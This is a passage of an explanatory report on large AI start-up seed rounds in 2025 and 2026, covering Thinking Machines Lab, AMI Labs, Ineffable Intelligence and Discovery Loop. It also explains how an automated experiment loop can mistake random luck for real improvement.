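These rules do not require a public benefit corporation to publish its research, limit its profits or spend a minimum amount on its cause. A company with this status can still make large commercial commitments. Anthropic, also a Delaware public benefit corporation according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), has promised at least $276.2 billion to three cloud companies.

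Shareholders can also give up a company's public benefit status more easily than they once could. Justia's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers. At that time, holders of two-thirds of the shares had to approve giving up the status. Delaware repealed that requirement in 2020, so a simple majority is now normally enough unless the charter requires more. At either of the reported valuations, the founders and staff would hold most of Discovery Loop's shares, so for now the decision is probably theirs.

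### Dean's reason for choosing the form

Dean told *The New York Times*, in a remark quoted by Axios, that the company "might" act against its pure financial interest. This wording fits Delaware law, which permits such decisions but very rarely compels them. Dean said at Stanford that the company became a public benefit corporation to advance science and share the results, according to Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), but sharing is voluntary unless the charter requires it.

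Ordinary companies can be generous too. In the same Stanford talk, Dean recalled that Google released TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, for free so that researchers everywhere could reproduce and extend one another's work. Google didn't need to be a public benefit corporation to do this, because its directors could reasonably expect free software to help the business in the long run, and courts seldom second-guess such judgments.

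The legal form would matter more if someone tried to buy Discovery Loop. When the directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control for cash, they generally have to seek the best price for shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation can recommend a lower offer from a buyer who would keep the research going or publish more of it. But the shareholders would still have to approve a merger, and they can hold out for the highest price.

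## Thinking Machines Lab: a $2 billion seed round and what followed

In mid-2025, a few months after its February launch, the San Francisco AI company Thinking Machines Lab raised a seed round of about $2 billion, larger than Discovery Loop's. Its founder, Mira Murati, was OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024. She took about 20 colleagues with her, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Her chief scientist, John Schulman, is an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT.

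Investors had little else to judge the company by. In April 2025 it had no revenue or products, according to Reuters' *A16z eyes leading mega round in former OpenAI CTO’s startup Thinking Machines* (2025). On its website, the company said it wanted to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable", a goal that almost any AI laboratory could claim.

### The price and the investors

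Reports value Thinking Machines Lab at either $10 billion or $12 billion, depending on whether they include the $2 billion raised. Bloomberg Law's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) specifies that the $10 billion was pre-money, while Fortune (2026) and others use the post-money figure of $12 billion. The investors therefore bought about a sixth of the company, a larger share than Discovery Loop would have sold at its rumoured $10 billion valuation.

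The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, the other investors include Accel, Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, ServiceNow, the trading firm Jane Street and the government of Albania, where Murati was born. Nvidia, AMD and Cisco all sell equipment for AI data centres, so Alphabet had a precedent for investing in a huge AI seed round while hoping to supply the start-up.

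Murati reportedly kept an unusual amount of control, enough that investors could not overrule her. Press reports in 2025 said that her vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined, and that the founders' shares carry 100 times the normal number of votes.

### Whether $2 billion can be a seed

Garfinkle reports, using figures from the private-company database PitchBook, that the largest seed round of 2015 was $50 million, for the company behind the drug Addyi. The largest to close in 2025 by early April was $200 million, for Lila Sciences, which applies AI to laboratory research. Murati's $2 billion round was ten times the size of Lila's and 40 times the size of the 2015 round.

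Bigger seed rounds came in between. Yuga Labs, a crypto company, raised $450 million in 2022, and Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, raised $1 billion in 2024. PitchBook's list of very large seed rounds also includes Quibi, a short-video service for phones, which raised more than $1 billion before launching in 2020 and shut down the same year.

The serious objection to a multibillion-dollar seed round, which Garfinkle compared to "jumbo shrimp", is that it makes high returns harder to earn. If later rounds halve their share, investors who paid $2 million for 20% of an ordinary start-up would end up with 10%, and would make ten times their money if the company became worth $200 million. Murati's investors, who paid $2 billion, would end up with a twelfth of Thinking Machines. To make ten times their money, they would need the company to become worth $240 billion, and very few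 companies ever do.

An ordinary seed round also limits how much investors lose on a bad idea, because they see what the founders do with a small sum before deciding on a larger one. Murati's investors committed $2 billion without first seeing how her company used a smaller amount.

The defence of such a large seed round is that some ideas are expensive to test. A company cannot find out with $2 million whether it is good at training large AI models. Garfinkle also points out in *Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion ‘seed’ funding* (2025) that seed rounds had been growing for years before the AI boom, and that the cost of developing AI sped this up. That cost seems a fair reason for a seed round of hundreds of millions of dollars. It is harder to say whether the test needed $2 billion, since outsiders don't know how much of the money the company has spent.

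The label "seed" is most misleading when people compare rounds. A list of the largest seed rounds puts OpenAI's former technology chief alongside unknown founders with a prototype, though their rounds may have little in common except that each was the company's first.

### Tinker

Murati confirmed the round in July 2025 and promised a first product "in the next couple months", according to techyes' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion*. She roughly kept to that schedule. Tinker came out in October, according to Contrary Research, which publishes studies of start-ups.

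Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, or training a finished AI model further for a particular job. An insurer, for example, might want a model that handles claims the way its best staff do. The insurer writes a program that calls four Tinker functions. One makes the model produce answers, which the insurer's own code scores. Another calculates how to change the numbers inside the model to make good answers more likely. A third makes those changes, and the last saves the result. The program repeats this many times, while Tinker schedules the work on its chips and recovers from failures.

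Customers start from models that other companies have released, so Thinking Machines could sell this service before it had its own model. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the service began with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20. Early users included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, and businesses followed.

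The company says some customers have trained models that beat the leading general models at the customers' own tasks. But users chose to make these successes public, so they don't show how often fine-tuning fails to help. The company also gives the example of a small Qwen model that used tools correctly 42.9% of the time before fine-tuning, 63.2% after the standard method and 70.6% after a newer one from researchers at MIT.

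Thinking Machines' revenue is not publicly known. One indirect clue is its $65 million-a-year deal with Crusoe, the data-centre company in Radical Ventures' portfolio, for computing to run Inkling and other models (ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026)). At $3 an hour per chip, that would pay for about 2,500 chips running around the clock. Thinking Machines probably expects substantial use of the models, but running them could still cost more than they bring in.

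### The loss of most of the co-founders

Thinking Machines had six co-founders. Andrew Tulloch was the first to leave, joining Meta in late 2025 after initially turning it down. Contrary Research mentions a $1.5 billion package for Tulloch, which would be three-quarters of the seed round, while Fortune says only that Meta's reported offers reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

More people left Thinking Machines in January 2026, including Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, who had earlier worked with Discovery Loop's Quoc Le at Google. According to Contrary Research, Zoph, co-founder Luke Metz and researcher Sam Schoenholz told Murati that they were unhappy with the company's direction, and proposed that Zoph have the final say on technical decisions. Murati replied that she was unhappy with Zoph's productivity. The three had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta about moving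 together. The company fired Zoph, and all three went to OpenAI. The Decoder counted five departures in a week.

Another co-founder, Lilian Weng, left in July. Weng cited stress and illness and rejoined OpenAI within days (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). Weng's new job is on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved systems carry out the next round of improvements.

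That meant four of the six co-founders had left in less than a year. By November a third of the team had left, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026).

### The Inkling models

The company nevertheless released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, about a year after the seed round. It has 975 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 41 billion of them at a time (Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026)). Its weights are open, so anyone can download and modify the model. According to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the company admitted that Inkling was not the best model available and presented it as one for businesses to fine-tune. Customers who want to do that may well pay to use Tinker, which fits the company's business.

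Two weeks later, Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small, which performs about as well as Inkling at roughly a quarter of the size. Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, followed on 5 November. It scored 31 on a combined index of tests, 18 points more than Inkling-Small and level with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). It cost $1.18 per test task, compared with $7.77 for the Google model.

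Inkling 2 Small scored 25% on one coding test, compared with 11% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at a medium setting. On another, which involves working in a command-line terminal, it scored 13% and Sonnet scored 30%. Inkling gave fewer false answers than its predecessor, but mainly because it declined to answer more questions.

The company launched Inkling 2 Small with closed weights and planned to release them the following week, after outside safety testing (Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026)). By Artificial Analysis' rankings, the release would have made it the best open model from outside China. Any lead was short, because by 3 December Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted Amazon's Ergo as the best American open model.

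Thinking Machines has therefore shown that it can train competent models and improve them quickly, even after losing most of its founders, but it has not caught up with the leading labs.

### The search for a second round

In November 2025, when Tinker was its only product on sale, the company was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to OODA Loop's *Murati’s Thinking Machines in Funding Talks at $50 Billion Value*. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Aims to Quadruple Valuation to $60 Billion* cites a figure of up to $60 billion. The January departures unsettled investors, and the round failed.

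In March 2026 Nvidia made a "significant investment" of undisclosed size in Thinking Machines (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). Thinking Machines also agreed to use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's new systems, with the first due in early 2027. A gigawatt of AI data centres costs tens of billions of dollars to build, far more than the company has raised, so it will have to rent the capacity or find someone else to finance it.

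A new attempt at a full round became public in September. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first put the amount at at least $1 billion, then revised it to between $5 billion and $6 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, reports that the details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had briefed its own investors. Accel would lead the round, Nvidia would provide about half the money, and the pre-money valuation would be at least $40 billion. In early November the company was still preparing the round and was now aiming to raise $5 billion.

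The valuation has dropped by a fifth if the earlier $50 billion was a pre-money figure, like the current $40 billion. If the $50 billion was post-money, the comparable figure is now $45 billion, and the drop is only a tenth. FutureSearch's figure of about $45 billion for Thinking Machines is probably this post-money valuation.

Even at the lower price, the seed investors' sixth of the company would be worth about $6.7 billion on paper, more than three times what they paid, before dilution from the shares Nvidia bought in March. Some of that gain may have little to do with Murati's company. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $350 billion in April 2026, so investors were paying much more for AI companies in general. Nvidia, which would put up half the new money, also stands to sell the company many chips.

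### The comparison with Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop's reported target of a $50 billion valuation looks ambitious next to this history, since the company has released nothing. Thinking Machines failed to get that valuation with one product on sale, and a year later it was asking for $40 billion with two generations of models. Investors may think more highly of Dean's team, but the comparison is a good reason to treat $50 billion as a starting point for negotiation.

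The departures show the risk of valuing a company by its founders. Discovery Loop's four founders have worked together much longer than Murati's group had, which makes a similar quarrel less likely, but their history does little to stop a rival from making enormous offers to the other 39 people. Thinking Machines released all its models after the January split, so a company with a working team and plenty of money can survive losing famous founders.

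Thinking Machines' timetable is a poor guide to Discovery Loop's. Thinking Machines could sell Tinker within months because the service ran on other companies' models, and anyone can test Inkling. Discovery Loop plans to be its own first customer, so its early progress may be better experiments that outsiders never see. A first year with few public results would be weaker evidence of trouble than it would have been at Thinking Machines.

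Tinker's customers decide which experiments to run, whereas Discovery Loop wants agents to decide. Even complete sales figures for Tinker would therefore not show whether agents can choose experiments well.

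## AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence: the other billion-dollar seeds of 2026

Two other AI start-ups, AMI Labs in Paris and Ineffable Intelligence in London, raised seed rounds of just over $1 billion in the spring of 2026. Both disclosed their valuations, which Discovery Loop has not done, so outsiders can work out what share of each company the investors bought. Both founders also want to move away from training AI mainly on human text, the method OpenAI and its rivals use to build large language models (LLMs) such as those behind ChatGPT.

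### AMI Labs

Yann LeCun resigned from Meta in November 2025 after twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and a month later he founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun runs the company.

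The venture firms Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital and HV Capital co-led the round with Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Sacra's *AMI Labs* lists many more backers, including Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota's venture arm, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the French state bank Bpifrance.

The round grew a lot while AMI was raising it. In January, the press reported that AMI was seeking $500 million at the same $3.5 billion valuation, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. If that figure was also pre-money, investors would have received an eighth of the company. They ended up with more than a fifth, so AMI raised the extra money by issuing more shares at the same price.

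AMI builds what it calls world models, which predict how a scene will change, including in response to an action. Much of any scene is unpredictable. For example, a model that generates the next frame of a video from a moving car has to predict how every leaf beside the road will move, and it will get this wrong. AMI's method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each frame into a list of numbers and predicts the next list instead of the next picture. Training favours numbers that the model can predict, so the list can omit details like the leaves while still describing the road.

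A model that turned every picture into the same list of numbers would always predict the next list correctly, but it would be useless. To prevent this, AMI's researchers penalize the model during training when the numbers don't vary across pictures in roughly the pattern of a bell curve.

LeCun also argues that such models are easier to control than LLMs. He told *Newsweek*, in an interview quoted by VentureBeat, that their design allows them only to pursue the goals that people set. This is true only in a narrow sense, because the software looks for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to the goal, and if the prediction is wrong, those actions can produce a different result.

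### What AMI has published

AMI's most informative result so far is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper from October. In one of its tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze using camera images. A single world model that planned every small movement succeeded in 18% of attempts. *H-JEPA* stacks two more models on top of it, and one step of the top model covers four steps of the bottom one. The position of a leg is hard to predict that far ahead, so the top model keeps the robot's location and drops the pose of its legs. It plans a rough route to the goal, and the first stage of that route becomes the target for the model below, which plans in finer steps. With all three levels, the robot succeeded in 73% of attempts, and the planning took less computing.

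More levels did not always help. With a fourth level, success in the maze fell to about 63%, although the drop could be chance because there were only three training runs. The three-level version did badly at pushing a block into place, probably because the recordings for that task were short and left less usable training data. The team also trained a version on video of real robots, but only compared its plans with the recordings and did not run them on a robot.

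All five authors list AMI as an affiliation. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) points out that most earlier papers by AMI's staff carried the names of former employers, so outsiders could not easily tell what the company itself had done. However, the same article treats another October paper, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), as AMI's most ambitious public test. *RoboJEPA* lists Meta's research laboratory and several Montreal institutions as affiliations, but not AMI. The confusion is understandable, because one of its senior authors, Mahmoud Assran, was joining AMI at about the same time.

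Meta's paper still matters to AMI because it tests LeCun's approach on a much larger scale. Zholus and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of robot video, and found that prediction errors fell smoothly as they used more compute. On a real robot arm, the larger models were better at grasping and moving objects, while smaller ones often opened the gripper by accident. The results support LeCun's idea, but they also suggest that good world models will be expensive, which helps explain why AMI wanted a billion dollars. Meta has released all its trained models for anyone to use, so AMI is competing with LeCun's well-funded former employer.

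LeCun and his *H-JEPA* co-author Randall Balestriero went further in a study posted on 29 October. They say a small, well-trained model represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. This is compatible with Meta's finding, since a small world model could beat a huge LLM on such a test and still lose to a larger world model. However, the result is about how well the model represents the world, and doesn't show that it can do what customers will pay for.

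AMI has no public product. In the spring, the healthcare software company Nabla announced an exclusive partnership to build agents on AMI's models, but LeBrun co-founded Nabla and ran it before joining AMI, so the deal is weak evidence of outside demand. In September Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Begeek's *World models* (2026) interprets such companies' silence as strategic, because naming a market early would help competitors copy them. That may be right, but the silence is equally consistent with not having found a market yet.

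LeCun told the BBC in July that he hoped for industrial uses in 2027. In August FutureSearch put the median date for AMI's first public product or model at May 2028, and gave a 15% chance that a world model would beat the leading LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028. FutureSearch acknowledges that, unlike LeCun, it believes in LLMs.

### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence was a few months old when it announced its $1.1 billion seed round on 27 April 2026. Silver spent more than a decade at DeepMind, where he led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. According to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, the round valued it at $5.1 billion post-money and was Europe's largest seed to date.

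Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led Ineffable Intelligence's round. The other investors include Nvidia, Google, Index Ventures, DST Global and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). Quartz (2026) cites a report that Nvidia put in at least $250 million, which would be nearly a quarter of the money and give it about 5% of the company. Muvija M reported for Reuters that the state-owned British Business Bank invested $20 million, which would have bought about 0.4%.

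Silver's method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. AlphaGo began by studying human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, played against itself, and beat the 2016 version of AlphaGo 100 games to none. Ineffable wants similar results far beyond board games, using agents that learn by trial and error in simulations instead of from internet text, according to Particle's *David Silver’s Ineffable Raises $1.1 Billion for Experiential AI With UK Backing*.

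Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and the rules decide who has won. A simulation of a factory or a living cell is only approximate, and an agent that practises in it millions of times may learn to exploit the simulation's errors. Many worthwhile goals also have no agreed score. AlphaGo Zero is therefore strong evidence that an agent can go beyond human examples when it has an accurate simulation and an agreed score, but it doesn't show how often people can supply both.

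In April the company's stated mission was to "make first contact with superintelligence" by creating a "superlearner", and its agents were still at the planning stage. Its investors were paying mainly for Silver's record, though in this case that record is in the method the company intends to use.

### What share the investors bought

The reported valuations, $3.5 billion and $5.1 billion, make Ineffable look almost half as expensive again as AMI. Most of that gap comes from comparing a pre-money figure with a post-money one. With the new money included, AMI was worth $4.53 billion, and Ineffable's valuation was only about 13% higher. The shares sold were also close:

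AMI: $1.03 billion ÷ ($3.5 billion + $1.03 billion) = 22.7%

Ineffable: $1.1 billion ÷ $5.1 billion = 21.6%

The table below covers AI companies' first large rounds of $1 billion or more that investors or the press commonly call seeds. FutureSearch's $5 billion valuation of Safe Superintelligence could be pre-money or post-money, so the table gives both possible shares.

| Company | Announced | Amount | Valuation | Age of company | Share sold |
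|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion, pre-money | 5 months | 16.7% |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Undisclosed | 4 months | Unknown |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion, post-money | A few months | 21.6% |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion, pre-money | About 3 months | 22.7% |
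| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion, basis unclear | 3 months | 16.7% or 20% |

The ages are approximate because companies rarely have one clear starting date. Bloomberg described AMI as less than three months old in March, while Stanciuc puts its age at four months, probably counting from LeCun's departure from Meta.

AMI and Ineffable each sold about twice as large a stake as Humans& did in January, so selling a tenth of the company is not standard for a large seed round. If Discovery Loop had sold the same share as either of them, its $1.2 billion would imply a post-money valuation of $5.3 billion to $5.6 billion. The $10 billion valuation reported in August would be nearly double that, but valuations of young AI laboratories were rising fast during 2026, as two other companies show.

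### Discovery Loop's rank

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory that wants to train AI with less data and computing, was worth $6 billion in October, four times its January value. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that it raised $1 billion in a round led by Index Ventures and Lux. It had already raised $180 million in January.

Mirendil launched in June with a $200 million seed round at a valuation of around $1 billion. Its chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, once co-led a team at Google DeepMind. In November the company announced another $1 billion, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026). It did not disclose the new valuation, but reports in September mentioned $5 billion.

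A third company, Emulate, was seeking a smaller round. Its founders worked on Genie, Google DeepMind's world model, and in September it was in talks to raise up to $700 million, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026).

Discovery Loop's round appears to be the second-largest AI seed so far, after Thinking Machines Lab's. The ranking is provisional, because databases often record deals months late and the round is only $100 million larger than Ineffable's.

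### Why the lists disagree

Mirendil raised $1.2 billion in its first five months, the same amount Discovery Loop announced after four. It is not in the table because it raised the money in two rounds and called the larger one a Series A. Splitting the money also meant that the June investors risked only $200 million before they saw any of the company's work.

Other companies don't label their rounds. Safe Superintelligence announced its first $1 billion only as money raised, and lists of large seed rounds include it because the company had no earlier round. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, made a much smaller sale of shares that year and called its $6 billion round of May 2024 a Series B. A list of first big rounds, regardless of label, might rank xAI above every company in the table.

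Project Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's company for applying AI to the physical world, launched in November 2025 with $6.2 billion, five times Discovery Loop's round, according to *Early Stage VC Pulse* (2026). But Bezos, who helps run the company, supplied part of that money. Without knowing how much came from outside investors, nobody can say whether its first outside round was larger than Discovery Loop's.

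Adding rounds together also makes seed sizes harder to compare. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion "in nine months". If that total includes January's $180 million, the October round was only about $820 million. Safe Superintelligence raised a further $2 billion in 2025, so a list of totals would show $3 billion for it, which could be mistaken for the size of its seed. PitchBook's review of early-stage deals in 2025 ranks that later round joint first with Thinking Machines Lab's seed and Reflection AI's $2 billion Series B. This comparison is reasonable for early-stage deals in general, but it is not a guide to the size of seeds.

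Reports of deals under negotiation can also lead to double counting. On 26 April, *Early Stage VC Pulse* described a $1 billion seed, led by Sequoia, for an unnamed laboratory founded by former Google employees. It called this the largest seed ever, although Thinking Machines had raised twice as much. The description fits Ineffable, which announced its round the next day, so a list compiled from such reports could easily show the two as separate rounds.

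Two AlleyWatch lists of July 2026 funding rounds are hard to reconcile. *The 12 Largest US Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) includes deals of up to $10 billion, but the largest in *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) is about $2.8 billion. The global list must use a narrower definition of a funding round or leave out some American companies.

### The same investors in several rounds

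Lightspeed invested in both Ineffable and Discovery Loop, as did Google, directly or through Alphabet. Ashurst, the law firm that advised Google on the Ineffable deal, confirms that investment. Nvidia invested in the Thinking Machines, AMI and Ineffable rounds, and later in Mirendil's seed. Andreessen Horowitz led Thinking Machines' seed and co-led Mirendil's. Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Google invested in both Mirendil's November round and Discovery Loop's, which the companies announced within two weeks of each other.

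The companies are pursuing quite different ideas, so an investor who backs several has not decided which is right. Nvidia and Google can also sell these companies chips or computing. Nvidia is not among the firms Dean named, possibly because Discovery Loop relies on Google's cloud and can use Google's chips there.

Google's investment in Discovery Loop looks less unusual beside the other deals. By the end of the year, Google had backed three new laboratories, each led by a former employee (Silver, Neyshabur and Dean). It may be deliberately keeping a stake in what former employees do next, although it has not described this as a policy.

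LeCun's personal investment in Discovery Loop is more surprising. AMI's premise is that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence, and Discovery Loop's agents presumably rely on LLMs. But he can believe that such agents run experiments well without expecting them to match human intelligence.

### Large seeds and ordinary ones

Companies worldwide announced 27 seed rounds of more than $100 million between the start of 2025 and March 2026, according to *The Largest Recent Seed Rounds Are All For AI Companies*, CryptoRank's repost of an article by Crunchbase, which tracks private companies. Unconventional AI, which designs energy-efficient chips, raised $475 million in December 2025, almost as much as Humans& raised a month later. Seeds of $10 million or more rose from 2% of seed deals in 2018 to 9%, but most seed rounds are still for $5 million or less.

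Rounds of $100 million or more account for a far larger share of seed and Series A money than of deals. *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare* (Garfinkle, 2026) cites Crunchbase's finding that these rounds received more than 40% of seed and Series A investment in the first weeks of 2026. The article's headline gives the figure as 40% of rounds, which is a very different claim. If 99 start-ups raised $6 million each and one raised $400 million, the large round would account for about 40% of the money but only 1% of the deals.

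Ordinary seed funding missed the boom, at least early in the year. February 2026 was a record month for venture capital, with total funding up nearly 780% from a year earlier, to about $189 billion. Seed funding fell about 11% to $2.6 billion, according to Crunchbase figures in Fortune (2026). The fall may turn out smaller because Crunchbase learns of many small deals late, and one month of data doesn't establish a trend. The figures also don't show that the giant rounds took money from small start-ups, since backers such as Nvidia and Samsung would probably not have spent it on $3 million seed rounds.

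AMI's round in March equaled 40% of all seed funding in February. With deals that large, total seed funding can rise in a month when almost every ordinary start-up raises less.

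## Discovery Loop's plan to automate experiments

Discovery Loop describes its plan in only a few paragraphs on its website. Research in most fields repeats the same steps, which the company calls the experimental loop: propose an experiment, implement it, run it, evaluate the result and choose the next one. People still do most of this work by hand, usually one experiment at a time, and the company thinks this is what slows science down. It wants AI models to do all the steps and run thousands of experiments at once.

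Every such loop needs an evaluator, a test or measurement that scores each result and determines what the system keeps. For a program that sorts names, the evaluator could be a timer plus a check that the names come out in order. For a medicine, the final evaluator is a clinical trial.

The company believes its approach will be "able to solve any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering. This is a very broad claim, because many measurable outcomes are of little use to an automated loop. Doctors can measure whether patients are alive five years after a treatment, but each result takes five years. A school can measure exam marks, but a teacher can raise them by drilling pupils on old papers. A loop improves whatever its evaluator measures, which may not be what people wanted.

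Dean was more modest in the launch thread that Jacobs reprinted, writing that the approach could help with "important subproblems in nearly every one of the fourteen" Grand Challenges. One of these challenges is access to clean water. A loop might find a filter that removes salt with less energy, but many people lack clean water because nobody has laid pipes to their homes.

### Computers first, laboratories later

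Discovery Loop is starting with machine-learning research and engineering, where the experiment and the evaluator are both software. By early November, Dean had added hardware design to the initial fields. 刘 reports that Dean said in a talk at Stanford that the company chose these fields because their experiments can run entirely on computers, whereas equipment, measurements and materials limit the pace in biomedicine and materials science. Medicines and cheaper solar energy are therefore later targets, and the company has given no dates for them.

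Discovery Loop also plans to use its automated research to improve its own models and software before it moves into other fields. The people who build the system will then see its mistakes within hours, instead of waiting for a customer to complain.

Dean and Ghemawat had already tried something similar on a small scale. While still at Google, Dean told an audience at Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, that the two had been using an agent to speed up low-level software. They instructed it to measure the software's speed, change the code, measure again and repeat, according to 张 in *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean：AI已达初级工程师水平，推理硬件是下一个关键战场*. This is close to an ideal case for automation, since a speed test takes seconds and costs almost nothing. Experiments on how to train a model are slower, and their results are less clear.

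### One experiment from start to finish

An invented but typical experiment shows what the loop has to do and where it uses the software the company built after its launch.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error, and a setting called the learning rate controls how large the adjustments are. Many teams lower the learning rate gradually throughout training. Suppose an agent reads the records of earlier runs, notices that progress slowed as the rate fell, and proposes keeping the rate high for the first 80% of training, then lowering it quickly.

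The agent now changes the training program through a coding harness, software that lets a model read and edit files, run programs and see the error messages. The version control system gives the agent its own copy of the code and records every change, so anyone can later recover the exact program that produced a result. The company may have written its own system because ordinary version control suits people who make a few changes a day, and thousands of agents could make far more.

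Dean said at Y Combinator that agents often go off track after 30 or 40 steps of a long task. 张 reports that Dean suggested giving the agent written instructions for procedures it will need often, or letting several agents try different routes while another model discards the bad ones.

The next step is a training run on a small model, say for one hour on eight chips instead of weeks on thousands. The cluster scheduler decides which machines run the job and when. The distributed file system spreads the training text across many machines so a thousand runs can read it at once. It also stores the results where other agents can find them.

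The evaluator then measures the model's prediction error on text it was not trained on. This error is hard to interpret without a baseline, which here is the same model trained in the usual way on the same text with the same amount of computing. If the baseline's error is 3.000 and the new version's is 2.991, the error has fallen by 0.3%.

Finally, the system decides whether to adopt the change, reject it or try a variation, such as lowering the rate after 70% or 90% of training. Failures are worth recording too, because the record can stop another agent from repeating the experiment. In November, Dean said that learning from earlier experiments was one of the company's main research topics.

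Google and other companies have for years automated much of this cycle with AutoML, software that tries out different model designs and settings. When Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released an agent-based loop called autoresearch in 2026, critics said it was largely a rediscovery of AutoML. According to Fortune (2026), AutoML systems tend to choose changes by random variation or simulated evolution, while an agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what might help. Dean said in November that researchers ten years ago had to write complicated programs to define what the search could try, and that they can now describe the goal in ordinary language.

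Agents have therefore mainly changed how the loop proposes and implements experiments. The loop still has to test which proposals work, and running more experiments makes that harder in one respect.

### How luck picks a winner

A model trained twice from different random starting values will get slightly different scores. Suppose these scores have a standard deviation of 0.1%, and the team has measured the baseline often enough to know its true score. A change that has no effect will then appear to beat the baseline by at least 0.3% about once in 740 tries. For a researcher who tests one idea, a 0.3% improvement is therefore good evidence that the idea works.

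An automated loop that tests 1,000 useless changes has a 74% chance of producing at least one result that good. The table shows how much improvement the best change in a batch will appear to make, on average, when none of the changes has any effect.

| Useless changes tested | Apparent improvement of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.15% |
| 100 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.32% |
| 10,000 | 0.39% |

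The remedy is to rerun the winner from new random starting values and judge it only by the new score. On average, the useless winner's new score will show no improvement, but averaging it with the lucky 0.32% would still leave an apparent gain of about 0.16%.

More realistically, suppose 10 of the 1,000 changes reduce the error by 0.2% and the other 990 do nothing. The loop tests each change once and keeps those whose measured error falls by at least 0.2%. About 5 good changes and 23 useless ones will pass, so more than four-fifths of the apparent discoveries will be false.

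The loop then runs each of these 28 changes four more times. Averaging four results halves the random error to 0.05%. If the loop keeps only the changes whose new average is at least 0.1% better, it will keep nearly all of the 5 good ones and usually at most one useless one. This takes about 110 extra runs, or 11% more computing. The other 5 good changes are lost because random error pushed their first results below the threshold. The loop could keep some of them by lowering its first threshold, but it would then have to rerun many more useless changes.

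Better proposals help a lot. If 100 of the 1,000 changes were good instead of 10, about 70% of those that passed the first test would be real improvements. An agent that reads papers and earlier results could therefore be much more useful than a random search, even if most of its ideas still failed.

### What reruns cannot fix

Fresh runs remove luck, but they do not correct a bad evaluator. If the test text happens to contain a lot of computer code, a change that helps the model with code but makes it slightly worse at everything else will score well every time. To catch this, researchers keep a held-out test, which is separate material that the loop never uses to choose between changes. If the improvement is 0.3% on the usual test and zero on the held-out one, the loop has probably adapted to the quirks of the usual test.

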